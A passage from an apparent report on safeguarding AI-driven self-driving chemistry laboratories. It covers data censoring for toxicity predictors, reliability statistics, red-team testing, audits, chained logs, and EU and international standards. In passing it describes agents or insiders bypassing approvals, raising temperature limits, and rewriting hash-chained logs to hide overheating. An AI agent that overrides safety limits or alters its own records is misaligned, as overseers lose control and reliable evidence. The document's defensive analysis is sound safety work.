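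The laboratory should therefore ask who can access the weights. A remote user who can only send text to an open-weight planner still has to get past its refusals, but the owner, or an intruder who controls the computer that stores the model, may not have to.

### Withholding or degrading the data

Refusals can fail, so a more basic defence is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Campbell and colleagues tested this for property predictors, models that take a molecule's structure and return a number such as its toxicity. Chemists use toxicity predictors to avoid harmful molecules, but someone else could use them to find harmful molecules.

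If the owner of a dataset deletes the most sensitive entries before sharing it, a model may still be able to extrapolate to them from the rest. A model that learns from the less toxic 90% of a dataset which structural features go with toxicity can often rank the missing 10% reasonably well.

Campbell and colleagues compared deleting sensitive data with introducing two kinds of deliberate error. Label noise changes the measured value attached to a sensitive molecule. Feature noise keeps the value but replaces the molecule with a similar one, so the model learns a false connection between structure and property.

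Feature noise works partly because errors in the input flatten a model's predictions. In the simplest case, a straight-line fit, random errors in the input multiply the slope by

spread of true inputs² ÷ (spread of true inputs² + spread of errors²)

where spread means the standard deviation. If the errors are as widely spread as the true inputs, the slope halves. A molecule that should score 8 units above average then appears to be only 4 above it, so the most extreme molecules no longer stand out. Label noise makes predictions more scattered but does not flatten them in this way.

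The most realistic trial used measurements of how strongly drug-like molecules prefer an oily liquid to water. This property is a harmless stand-in for toxicity. Campbell and colleagues treated the top 10%, 50% or 90% of the values as sensitive and measured how well the model still ranked molecules it had not seen. With feature noise at its maximum, the ranking score fell by:

| Share of the data treated as sensitive | Loss for sensitive molecules | Loss for all other molecules |
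|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 12% |
| 50% | 77% | 38% |
| 90% | 113% | 60% |

A loss of 100% means the ranking is no better than chance, and 113% means it is slightly reversed. By contrast, deleting the sensitive entries did not reduce accuracy for sensitive molecules when these molecules made up 10% or 50% of the data.

The method is promising when only a small part of the dataset is sensitive. Losing 12% of the ranking accuracy elsewhere may be acceptable if it makes the model useless on the top tenth. The method is hard to justify when half the dataset is sensitive, because the predictions that honest chemists need lose more than a third of their accuracy.

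A laboratory administrator can't switch off feature noise, unlike many other guardrails, because the model never learned the correct connection. But someone with the original data can retrain the model. When 90% of the data was sensitive, retraining on about a tenth of the clean sensitive entries was enough to recover the accuracy, whichever method had censored them. When half or less was sensitive, feature noise resisted retraining better than deletion or label noise did. Campbell and colleagues intend feature noise as a defense against individuals and small groups, since a state could produce its own data. The method also can't withdraw a dataset that is already public.

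If a laboratory uses a toxicity predictor as a guardrail, training it on censored data would make it least accurate for the most poisonous molecules, which are the ones it most needs to catch. The laboratory would need a predictor trained on the full data, kept on a restricted computer that returns only a pass or a refusal. It would also need to limit repeated queries, because a user could otherwise learn a lot from the pattern of refusals. The percentages above may not apply to real toxicity data, because the trial did not include any.

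### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a laboratory tests an interlock 300 times and it works every time. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^300. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a guardrail has no failures in 300 trials, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. One failure in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

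Showing that a guardrail fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If each physical trial lasts half an hour, 300 trials take 150 hours, which is feasible, but 30,000 would take more than a year and a half of continuous testing. This is a good reason to prefer simple devices, for which engineers can also find evidence of reliability in proofs, inspections and records from other industries.

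The trials must be independent, and repeating a few scenarios many times does not make them so. Suppose the 300 trials consist of ten scenarios run 30 times each, and a scenario that passes once always passes. The laboratory then has only ten independent results, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 26% for the share of scenarios that would fail.

If the 1,131 runs in which the GPT models resisted an insistent operator in Alt's tests were independent, they would put the rate of giving way below 0.3%. But the runs covered at most eleven tasks, and repeats of a task differed only through randomness in the models' replies. If each task always gave the same result, the runs would show only that the models give way on less than about 24% of tasks. The right limit is probably between these two figures, which is why Alt used the task, not the run, as the unit in the main statistical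 comparisons.

Results from even 300 independent trials apply only to cases like those tested. For instance, repeating the scenarios that LabGuard's rules covered would not have revealed the scenarios for which it had no type of rule.

A 1% failure rate also gives little protection against a persistent attacker, who would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts. A test of 300 trials with no failures therefore can't rule out a weakness that an attacker making as many attempts would probably find.

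Testers who deliberately attack a guardrail should therefore report how much effort they spent instead of a failure rate. They could state, for example, that three experienced testers with an ordinary customer's login spent 40 hours each and failed to get a forbidden order as far as the robots. This shows what kind of attacker the guardrail has withstood, though not that the system is secure. If the testers succeed, the laboratory should fix the whole type of weakness they found, because blocking only the request that worked leaves similar requests unblocked.

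### Evidence for each layer

The tests described so far and in earlier work leave large gaps, especially below the planner:

| Layer | Evidence on mistakes | Evidence on attack or removal |
|---|---|---|
| Model's training and instructions | Large benchmarks, all outside a working laboratory | Lee and colleagues tested text requests, Yao and colleagues a simulated workflow; *LABSHIELD* covers deleted safety instructions |
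| Planner's self-checks | Panapitiya and colleagues compared protocols with an expert's | Their benchmark experiments contained only honest requests |
| Orchestrator | LabGuard's simulated scenarios | One unplanned bypass of the approval procedure in Toronto |
| Driver | Mostly design descriptions, such as *PUDA*'s | *PUDA* reports no test of the separation between agent and driver |
| Safety controller | Proofs for small designs | One intrusion at a refinery in 2017 |
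| Physical limits | Interlocks on the Therac-20 that prevented injuries from software faults | Surveys of how often factory workers defeat them |

The evidence on product and customer screening, including ChemCrow's list checks, is similarly thin.

Some of the evidence on accidents comes from real machines, such as the PREVENT trials with a mobile robot. But none of the studies in the table deliberately tested the removal of guardrails on a physical synthesis platform. The refinery and factory cases show that people attack and disable real safety equipment, but they can't establish how often a self-driving laboratory's protections would hold, because its planner, remote users and constantly changing experiments create different opportunities to defeat them.

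A laboratory could run such a test without making anything dangerous. It could declare a harmless dye a forbidden product and set a 35 °C limit for a vessel of water. Testers would then try to make the dye or heat the water to 40 °C, using the access of one party at a time: a remote customer, the agent, a maintenance technician, or an intruder with a stolen account. A separate hard-wired cut-out, which the testers may not touch, would protect the equipment.

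The laboratory should also switch off each layer in turn and check whether the others still work. If the orchestrator still stops the dye in all 20 attempts with the planner's check disabled, the two layers are at least partly independent. If disabling one check silently disables another, the two share a weakness that no test of the complete system would have revealed.

Four results would be worth recording for each attempt: whether the forbidden operation took place, which layer, if any, stopped it, whether the equipment reached a safe state, and how long it took someone to notice. The detection time may be the most useful, because a technician with enough time and the right keys will sometimes succeed. A guardrail that stays off for ten minutes before an alarm reaches the night staff is a much smaller problem than one that stays off until the next annual inspection. The laboratory can publish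 these results and the access each tester had, but keep the methods private until it has repaired the weaknesses.

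## Auditing a laboratory's guardrails

An audit checks whether the guardrails a laboratory claims to have are installed, running and protected from the people they restrain. A past test isn't enough, because it shows only how a guardrail behaved that day, and staff may since have changed a setting, shared a password or replaced a sensor. An independent auditor can do the audit in six steps. The last step, reconstructing a finished experiment, needs records that the laboratory must start keeping long before the auditor arrives.

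### List every guardrail and who can change it

The auditor starts with a table that lists each guardrail and everyone who can change it. Some laboratories already have part of this table. Möller and colleagues publish theirs for RoBridge, the checking service for their flow-chemistry robot. A remote agent with a personal key can request a setup, submit runs and read the records. An operator can also take the robot out of service for maintenance. Only a technician, who logs in with a PIN at the robot's computer, can certify which vials are in the machine.

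That table covers what people can do through RoBridge, but the auditor must also add anyone who can change RoBridge itself by editing its access-key file or its configuration file. Deleting a line from the key file revokes a key within seconds, and anyone who can edit the file can presumably add a key too. By default, RoBridge runs in a practice mode that never touches a device, but a single change to the configuration file switches it to real hardware.

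The laboratory's own list will omit anything its staff have forgotten. The auditor should therefore make a second list from the wiring diagrams, the account database and a walk around the room, then ask about every difference.

### Trace one rule to the device that enforces it

Next, the auditor picks one written rule and follows it to something that physically acts. Suppose the risk assessment says that a vessel must stay below 80 °C. The auditor might find these values:

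| Where the limit appears | Value |
|---|---|
| Signed risk assessment | 80 °C |
| Orchestrator's rule | 80 °C |
| Heater's driver | 4 to 150 °C |
| Safety controller | 85 °C |

The driver's range comes from an example in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It correctly describes what the heater can do, whatever is in the vessel. But anyone who can bypass the orchestrator and send commands to the driver is restricted only by the safety controller's limit. That limit is 5 degrees above the written rule, and someone has to justify the difference or remove it.

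A setting can also be written in a file but never reach the instrument. In the RoboChem-Flex campaign that Möller and colleagues describe, the first run failed because a file of constants set the measuring instrument's acquisition time to 1.64 seconds, and the instrument accepted only a few fixed values, such as 1.6. The operator then noticed that the agent had probably requested the wrong kind of scan. The updated file named the right one, but the agent's program did not read that line, and the instrument's default was different. These errors affected only measurements, but a temperature limit could be lost in the same way, and a heater that fell back on a default of 150 °C might give no error message.

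### Compare the running configuration with the approved one

The auditor should read the settings from each device, because the copy in the laboratory's files may differ. If the laboratory signs its configurations, the auditor can check the signatures with a public key obtained directly from the approver.

The comparison should also cover software versions, the planner's model and sensor calibrations. Zhang and colleagues propose a manifest that records these for each run, along with the devices used and the location of the logs. They treat a missing entry as a failure, and an auditor should too, since a blank field may hide a change.

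Comparing files can still miss changes made while the software runs. RoBridge corrects parts of the robot's control software in memory and leaves the original files untouched because other people use the same installation. An auditor who compared only the control software's files would find a perfect match and miss the corrections, which are in RoBridge's own code.

### Trigger each safety function with a harmless substitute

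The auditor needs to see the last device in the guardrail, such as a relay, operate. To test a temperature cut-out, an engineer can connect a lamp in place of the heater and put the sensor in hot water. If the lamp goes out at the right temperature, the sensor, controller and relay work together. Typing a false temperature into the software would leave at least the sensor untested.

Refusals are easier to test. The auditor could ask RoBridge to start a campaign before a technician has certified the vials, and again while the robot is under maintenance. RoBridge should refuse both times.

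Zhang and colleagues propose three ways to replay an experiment: run only the checks, run it in a simulation, or run approved operations on real hardware with a person's permission. The first two are practical to use on every rule, but neither shows that a relay opens. Triggering a safety function successfully once shows only that it worked at that time.

Testing a guardrail can leave it disabled. A second person should confirm afterwards that the heater is reconnected, the sensor is back in the vessel and any temporary settings are gone.

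### Review access rights and overrides

The auditor compares the list of accounts with the people who currently work at the laboratory, looks for shared logins, and tries a key that the laboratory says it has revoked. The auditor also pays particular attention to remote-desktop software, because although RoBridge's certification form opens only on the robot computer's own screen, someone far away may be able to fill it in if that computer allows remote access.

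*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail that includes approvals and waivers as well as technical events, so a reader can see what changed, when, and who authorised it. An override is a kind of waiver, so each one should be recorded with the name of the person who authorised it, a reason and an end time.

The most serious finding is a guardrail that was off with no override on record, because it means someone bypassed the procedure. The Toronto researcher's direct edit of an injection limit would be a similar finding, even though it did no harm.

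### Reconstruct one finished experiment

The auditor should choose the experiment, preferably one that ran overnight, so that the laboratory cannot pick its best example. The records should show who requested the experiment, which limits applied, which commands reached the hardware, what the sensors measured and what happened to the product. A final report is a poor substitute for these records. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) cites work by Luo and colleagues, who found that failures in AI-run research were often hard to detect from the manuscript alone, and that auditing was much more effective with full traces and code.

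Zhang and colleagues designed a record for this purpose. It covers both robot movements and instrument commands, and divides the life of each action into six types of event. For a command to heat a vessel to 60 °C, they would be:

1. *Proposal:* the planner requests 60 °C.
2. *Gate:* the safety checks pass or block the request, and the system stores the reason.
3. *Dispatch:* the system sends the command.
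4. *Acknowledge:* the heater accepts it.
5. *Complete:* the vessel reaches 60 °C and stays there.
6. *Compensate:* if something fails, the system records how it recovered.

Each event lists the earlier events that led to it, so an auditor can start from a hot vessel and work back to the check that allowed the heating. It helps to keep the fourth and fifth events separate because a heater can accept a command and then break down. Each measurement has a unit, a sampling time and a calibration version, and missing or out-of-date measurements are marked. The gate event also includes the version of the safety rule, the remaining safety margin and any operator override.

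The design makes the log harder to remove by requiring the system to store the proposal and the gate's decision before it sends a new command. Disabling the log therefore stops new work, whereas many laboratories could keep running without their logs.

Zhang and colleagues report no experiments that test whether the framework works. They have built the control engine and a database of commands, device events and raw messages, but the linked events and safety trials are still only planned. They acknowledge that the current database needs further access controls and tamper-evident storage to protect it from privileged users. Their paper is a useful checklist of what to record, but it provides no evidence that these records help auditors find more faults.

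VERID, Google's simulated copy of a robotic workcell, already produces run records, which Delley and colleagues call trace dossiers. Each dossier contains synchronized video and instrument readings, a log that links each line of the protocol to the resulting hardware commands, and the modelled state of the workcell before, during and after each block of commands.

These records helped explain VERID's weak dye dilutions. The agent suspected poor mixing, but an operator compared side-view video with the log and found that the pipette tips were drawing settled dye from the bottom of the wells. The well floor also partly blocked some tips. After the agent changed the protocol, each step diluted the dye by an average factor of 1.92 to 1.99, close to the intended 2.

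An auditor would want both the events that Zhang and colleagues propose, which record why the system allowed an action, and VERID's video, which shows what physically happened. However, VERID writes its dossiers directly to the agent's workspace, where the agent has tools that can change files. Delley and colleagues describe no protection against such changes, so a laboratory should send a copy elsewhere before the dossiers reach the workspace.

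The records also need to be linked. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inflated 25 research claims and had AI audit agents look for the errors. The audit agents were less accurate with the records of two other systems. In one case, the records contained all the evidence, but it was scattered across separate experiments.

### A chained log with three entries

In a chained log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it. Real systems use a cryptographic hash, but a simple rule shows how the chain works. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 31, add the temperature in the new entry, and keep the last three digits:

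| Entry | What it records | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved limit: 80 °C | 0 | 080 |
| 2 | Highest temperature: 92 °C | 080 | 31 × 80 + 92 = 2,572 → 572 |
| 3 | Temperature after cooling: 25 °C | 572 | 31 × 572 + 25 = 17,757 → 757 |

Suppose someone changes 92 to 79 to hide the overheating. The fingerprint of entry 2 should now be 559, but the log still shows 572. If the person changes that to 559 too, entry 3 still lists 572 as the previous fingerprint, so the two entries don't match.

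RoBridge keeps a log of this kind. Each entry records who acted, what they did and when, along with a hash of the robot's state before and after. The service can check the chain and report the first broken entry.

### What a perfect chain can hide

The person in the example can also recalculate entry 3, which gives a final fingerprint of 354. The whole chain is then consistent, and the record of the overheating is gone. A computer can do this for a million entries in seconds. Only someone outside the laboratory who has kept the original fingerprint, 757, can tell that anything changed.

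In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) makes the same point about logs in general, that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator runs the log. He also cites an investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which documented attempts to fake, edit or delete records of what the agents had done. A laboratory should therefore protect its logs from its agents as well as its staff.

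If the log's latest fingerprint is sent to an outsider every hour, an intruder can rewrite only about the last hour of the log unnoticed. RoBridge already lets anyone with a key read its log, so an auditor with a read-only key could download a copy every day. Even then, a dishonest laboratory could show one version of its log to the auditor and another to a customer. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording what agents do, deals with this by having several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint.

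In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) publish the fingerprints on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single party can easily rewrite. In their tests on simulated workloads, the system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and every split version of the log. Publishing fingerprints for 100,000 events cost $2.30. They consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties have not agreed on a neutral record keeper, so a laboratory with a regular auditor can use something simpler.

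A chain of log entries cannot recover an event that nobody recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues also warn that new entries may be false once an intruder controls the computer that writes the log. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) similarly notes that a record of a run does not guarantee that the run happened as recorded.

False entries can also be unintentional. In another campaign that Möller and colleagues describe, a robot measured the angle at which droplets met a surface. Three times, when the robot could not provide a measurement, the campaign program entered 180°, the theoretical maximum. Valid readings were around 70°, so the false values distorted the optimisation until the agent found them in a later review. A chained log would not have prevented this, because it would have preserved the false values as they were entered.

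The auditor therefore needs evidence independent of the log, such as readings from a calibrated thermometer brought from outside. The heater's electricity meter can also help. Suppose a vessel takes 0.4 kJ to warm by one degree, and the log records a rise from 20 to 54 °C. That rise takes 34 × 0.4 = 13.6 kJ. If the heater used 22 kJ, the vessel may have lost a lot of heat, or it may have reached about 75 °C. *Safe-SDL* recommends a similar comparison between simulation and measurement, since a persistent difference can mean a sensor is deteriorating.

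### A safety case for one claim

The auditor can combine the findings in a safety case. One claim in it might be that no remote user can raise the temperature limit, which is the temperature at which the safety controller switches off the heater. A remote user is anyone who works through a customer's account, including an agent acting for that customer.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
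|---|---|---|
| The controller accepts new limits only at its own panel | Wiring inspection, and failed attempts to change the limit over the network | Any network message that changes the limit |
| Nobody can operate the panel from a distance | A key switch in the circuit, and an inspection of the room | A remote-service connection, or a key left in the switch within reach of a robot arm |
| A remote user cannot alter the temperature the controller receives | A sensor wired directly to the controller and checked with the auditor's thermometer | A controller that takes its temperature from a shared database |
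| Staff do not raise the limit just because a customer asks | Change records with a reason and two approvals | A change that one person made after a customer's request |
| The limit is still the approved one | A reading from the panel that matches the signed configuration | A difference that nobody can explain |

The third row covers false readings, which can defeat the limit without changing it.

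All five parts have to hold, so any finding in the last column defeats the claim. The laboratory should then withdraw the claim until it has fixed the problem. It may still be able to defend a weaker one, for example that no remote user can heat the vessel above 95 °C, the temperature at which a hard-wired cut-out acts. The case does not cover maintainers or the owner, so they require separate claims.

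### Who should audit, and how often

The auditor should not have designed or installed the guardrails, and should not report to the person who runs the laboratory. Financial independence is harder to arrange, because an owner who hires the auditor can choose a more lenient one the next year. It is better for a major customer, an insurer or a regulator to choose the auditor and receive serious findings directly. The work usually needs a chemist, a control engineer and a security tester. AI audit agents can help search the logs, but they cannot physically check how the equipment is wired.

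The time between audits determines how long a missing guardrail can go unnoticed. If someone is equally likely to remove it at any time, and only an audit would reveal the removal, it would go unnoticed for half the interval on average. That is six months with annual audits and 12 hours with a daily automatic comparison of settings. A sensible schedule would combine daily comparisons, monthly trigger tests of the most important safety functions and a full outside audit every year.

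Some changes should trigger a new audit immediately:

- a new model, set of instructions or agent harness
- a new instrument or driver, or a repair to a safety device
- a looser limit or a more hazardous type of chemistry
- a new form of remote access
- a new owner or administrator
- an accident, a near miss or a guardrail that someone finds switched off
- a gap or break in the log

After a laboratory changes part of its system, the auditor usually needs to repeat only the affected steps. A new language model, for instance, is a reason to repeat the refusal tests but not to retest a pressure-relief valve.

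### Protecting secrets in the report

An auditor may need to see log entries that contain recipes competitors want or explain why a plan was dangerous. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key. The laboratory can then decrypt three entries out of a thousand, and the auditor can confirm that they belong to the unaltered log without reading the rest. The auditor must choose the three, because the laboratory could otherwise avoid entries that reflect badly on it.

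Publishing a hash of a secret can still reveal the secret. If the secret is the name of a reagent, a competitor can hash every name in a chemical catalogue and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the name before hashing prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

Zhang and colleagues plan to release their records in tiers, starting with cleaned records and simulated devices, and to replace restricted procedures with simulated ones. An audit report can also have a public and a confidential version. The public version would list the claims, the results, the date, who did the tests, and how much time and access they had. The confidential version would add exact settings, hazardous details and any weaknesses the laboratory has not yet repaired. The public version should still give the number and severity of unrepaired weaknesses, so that the laboratory cannot use confidentiality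 to hide a failed audit.

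## Standards and laws that could govern deployment

Almost everything an auditor would check is voluntary. In most places, a laboratory does not have to sign its settings, separate its safety controller or send its logs to an outsider unless a law, a customer or a funder requires it.

No published standard appears to deal specifically with self-driving laboratories. The nearest draft, on smart laboratory design, went to an ISO committee ballot in April 2026 (ISO, 2026). Its published scope lists site selection, layout and facilities but does not mention AI planners or tampering. *Safe-SDL* points out that laboratory networks spanning several countries would need international frameworks for liability, safety standards and incident response, which do not yet exist.

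The IEC, the international standards body for electrical equipment, already has a standard in force for automated laboratory equipment, IEC 61010-2-081 (IEC, 2019). It applies to instruments that measure or modify samples with little or no manual work, covers hazards such as released gases, and requires risk assessment and documented interlocks. It protects people near the machine but does not prevent misuse. For anything the standard does not cover, a laboratory has to borrow standards from other industries.

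### Safety integrity levels in numbers

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that rely on electrical or programmable equipment. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to chemical plants and other process industries. A safety function is a complete protective action. If a vessel overheats, for example, a sensor detects the heat, a controller responds and a relay cuts the current.

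Engineers give each function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which limits how often it may fail:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed (used at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (used more often) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
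| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

Suppose a vessel would overheat dangerously once in 10 years without a cut-out, and the laboratory will accept one such event in 2,000 years. The cut-out may then fail at most 10 ÷ 2,000 = 0.005 of the times it is needed, which is in the SIL 2 range.

Now suppose the cut-out develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average, and staff test it every year. A fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so the chance that the cut-out is broken when needed is about

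0.01 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.005

This just meets the target. But if someone forgets to remove an override and the cut-out stays off for one 62-hour weekend a year, that adds 62 ÷ 8,760, or about 0.007, which is more than all the hardware faults combined. The total is then 0.012, which is only SIL 1, and the vessel would overheat about once in 830 years instead of once in 2,000.

To meet a level, developers must not only reach the required number but also follow prescribed methods for design, testing and managing changes. IEC 61511 adds controls on bypasses. The numbers are much less useful against deliberate attack, because the calculation depends on how often the danger arises, which engineers can estimate for a failing pump but hardly for an intruder.

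### Robots, networks and autonomous products

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. One part applies to the robot's manufacturer and the other to whoever installs it in a working system. Both parts deal with emergency stops, speed limits and keeping people out of the robot's path. The 2025 revision added security requirements for cases where an intrusion could make the robot unsafe. A robot arm that meets the standard should not hit a technician, but it may still mix chemicals that react dangerously, such as bleach and acid.

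IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. The designer divides the system into zones, controls the connections between them, and gives each zone a target security level based on the expected attacker:

- level 1: casual or accidental violations
- level 2: deliberate attacks with simple means and few resources
- level 3: sophisticated attacks by people who know industrial control systems
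- level 4: similar attacks with extensive resources and strong motivation

A laboratory could put its safety controller in a level 3 zone and its results database in a level 2 zone. At level 4, the system must support two-person approval for actions with serious consequences. The standard's guidance exempts emergency actions, so one person can still stop the equipment immediately.

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, mainly driverless vehicles. The developer has to argue, with evidence, that the product is acceptably safe, and an independent assessor reviews the argument. The standard covers machine learning and changes after deployment, but does not set a minimum level of performance. It is the best fit for a planner built on a language model, as long as the assessor can challenge the developer's choice of claims.

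The five standards differ most in how they deal with a learning planner and with tampering:

| Standard | Research laboratory | Planner that learns | Deliberate tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Usable, if the laboratory or its supplier chooses it | Poorly; the 2010 edition advises against AI for correcting faults at SIL 2 and above | Recommends a security analysis where an attack is foreseeable |
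| IEC 61511 | Aimed at process plants, but the method transfers | No; the safety system has to work whatever the planner does | Requires a security risk assessment and controls on bypasses |
| ISO 10218 | Aimed at industrial sites, but useful for robot arms | No | Only where an intrusion affects robot safety |
| IEC 62443 | Aimed at industrial control, but the method transfers | Only as a software user with an account and permissions | Yes, though weakly against the owner |
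| UL 4600 | Aimed at vehicles, but the method transfers | Yes | Requires security in the safety case, but leaves most of the detail to other standards |

A laboratory would therefore need at least three of these standards: IEC 61508 or IEC 61511 for the cut-outs, IEC 62443 for access, and UL 4600's method for the planner. None of them covers what the laboratory makes or whom it supplies.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

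The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive and applies from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy, explains that an official correction moved the date from 14 January. Some guides still give the earlier date.

The regulation treats several machines as one if they are arranged and controlled to work as a whole. A robot arm, a liquid handler and a heater under one orchestrator could therefore count as a single machine. Anyone who builds a machine for their own use has the same duties as a manufacturer who sells one, so a university group that assembles its own platform may have to assess it.

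Its requirements on protection against corruption are unusually close to the subject of removal:

- Connecting another device, including a remote one, must not create a hazard.
- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical to safety and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption.
- The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely.
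- The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or change to its configuration, whether legitimate or not.

Under the requirement on remote devices, a manufacturer can't assume that a remote planner will behave well. The control system must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". Neither operators nor the machine may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. An agent that raised a vessel's temperature limit to finish a campaign would break this rule. A log of interventions and safety-software versions must remain available for five years after each upload so that national authorities can request it.

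The regulation also sets conditions for running a machine with a protective device off. The mode selector must disable all other modes, allow hazardous movements only while someone holds down a control, restrict those movements to reduced-risk conditions, and prevent anyone from triggering hazardous movements through the machine's sensors. If the machine cannot meet all four conditions, the selector must activate other protection for the technician. Many laboratories follow a less strict informal practice of taping down a door switch.

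The protection is weaker against insiders with authority. The clause on malicious attempts refers to third parties, a term that does not naturally describe the owner. A laboratory that built its own platform has both the manufacturer's duties and the power to undo the protections. The regulation also concerns the health and safety risks of the machine. It requires that products made during use do not endanger people, but this requirement addresses exposure around the machine, so it is a poor basis for screening a customer's order.

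### When a notified body has to assess the machine

Manufacturers can usually assess their own machines. The exceptions include the products in Part A of the regulation's Annex I, which must be assessed by a notified body, an organisation designated by a member state. Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such safety systems built in. For these machines, the notified body is required to assess only the safety system.

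The software must therefore perform a safety function and have self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. A camera system that stops a robot when a person approaches, and keeps learning from new images, would meet both requirements. A planner that only chooses experiments would not, however much it learns, because it does not perform a safety function. It is less clear whether the wording covers a camera model that engineers train once and then freeze. A manufacturer would be wise to ask a notified body before relying on the argument that a frozen model does not evolve.

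TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* suggests that anyone who writes a Model Hardware Standard file limiting a robot arm's speed may be producing a regulated safety component. That is plausible if the file is sold separately and people's safety depends on it. But a fixed speed limit does not learn, so the file would not need assessment by a notified body under the machine-learning entries in Part A.

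### Is research machinery exempt?

The EU's Machinery Regulation excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". The older Machinery Directive had the same exemption, and the European Commission's guide to that directive limits it to equipment that goes out of use when its research project ends. The guide says the exemption doesn't cover permanent installations or general laboratory equipment.

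A rig that a doctoral student builds for one project and then dismantles should therefore be exempt. A standard robot arm is not exempt just because a laboratory buys it. A commercial cloud laboratory that runs the same platform for many customers is unlikely to succeed in arguing that the platform is temporary, and a university that has run its platform for five years would also have a weak case.

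Even where the exemption applies, general workplace safety law protects the staff. A funder could also ask an exempt laboratory to follow the corruption rules, since a temporary rig can be as dangerous as a permanent one.

### How the AI Act applies

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts the heaviest duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including some safety components of regulated products. Until July 2026, an AI safety component in a machine was due to fall fully under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

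The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, stops most of the AI Act from applying directly to machinery and requires the European Commission to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028, according to the amended text reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as human oversight, cybersecurity, logs and reporting serious incidents.

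The Omnibus also delays the AI Act's high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 for AI systems in listed uses such as recruitment, which rarely concern a synthesis laboratory, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For about 18 months from January 2027, a machine with an AI safety function will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general requirements, possibly without the AI-specific ones. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) adds that the machinery sector has no harmonised standards on AI yet, and that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

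The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of a safety component. Software intended only for automation or better performance does not perform a safety function, which seems to exclude a planner that searches for higher yields. But the definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, so a planner might qualify if its mistake can overheat a vessel because nothing else limits the heater. A laboratory with an independent safety controller has a much better argument that its planner is not a safety component, which gives it a modest legal reason to keep the controller separate from the planner.

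The AI Act has its own exemption for AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A planner that a university built for its own research could qualify, but a general-purpose commercial model would not, because its developer built it for many other uses.

### Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers misuse. It requires member states to declare facilities that handle listed chemicals above certain quantities, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check many of these facilities.

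The Chemical Weapons Convention's declaration thresholds suit factories better than laboratories. Member states must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year. A laboratory robot making 10 grams an hour all year would produce about 88 kilograms, less than 0.3% of that amount. The rules for Schedule 1 chemicals are far stricter, but they also exempt very small research quantities from declaration. Routine inspections are therefore unlikely to reach most self-driving laboratories.

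The ban on chemical weapons itself has no minimum quantity, and member states must make any breach a crime for people on their territory, owners as well as customers. A member state can request a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, but none had done so by 2025.

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board heard a briefing on laboratory automation (OPCW, 2024). On the board's recommendation, the Director-General set up a working group on AI, whose mandate began in January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The group published its final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), in March 2026. A presentation by OPCW (2026) lists signs of misuse and responsible governance among the questions the group assessed, and one of the group's four subgroups dealt with prediction, synthesis and production.

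This is useful groundwork, but the board only advises. Member states would have to agree on any new duty to declare automated laboratories, and a duty based on quantity would still miss small ones. Requiring sites to declare their capabilities might work better, for example whether they can make highly toxic molecules without staff present and ship them to outside customers.

### National laboratory and chemical rules

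The US laboratory standard from OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, is still in force in 2026. It requires employers to have a written chemical hygiene plan to protect workers from exposure, but it doesn't require them to check who ordered an experiment.

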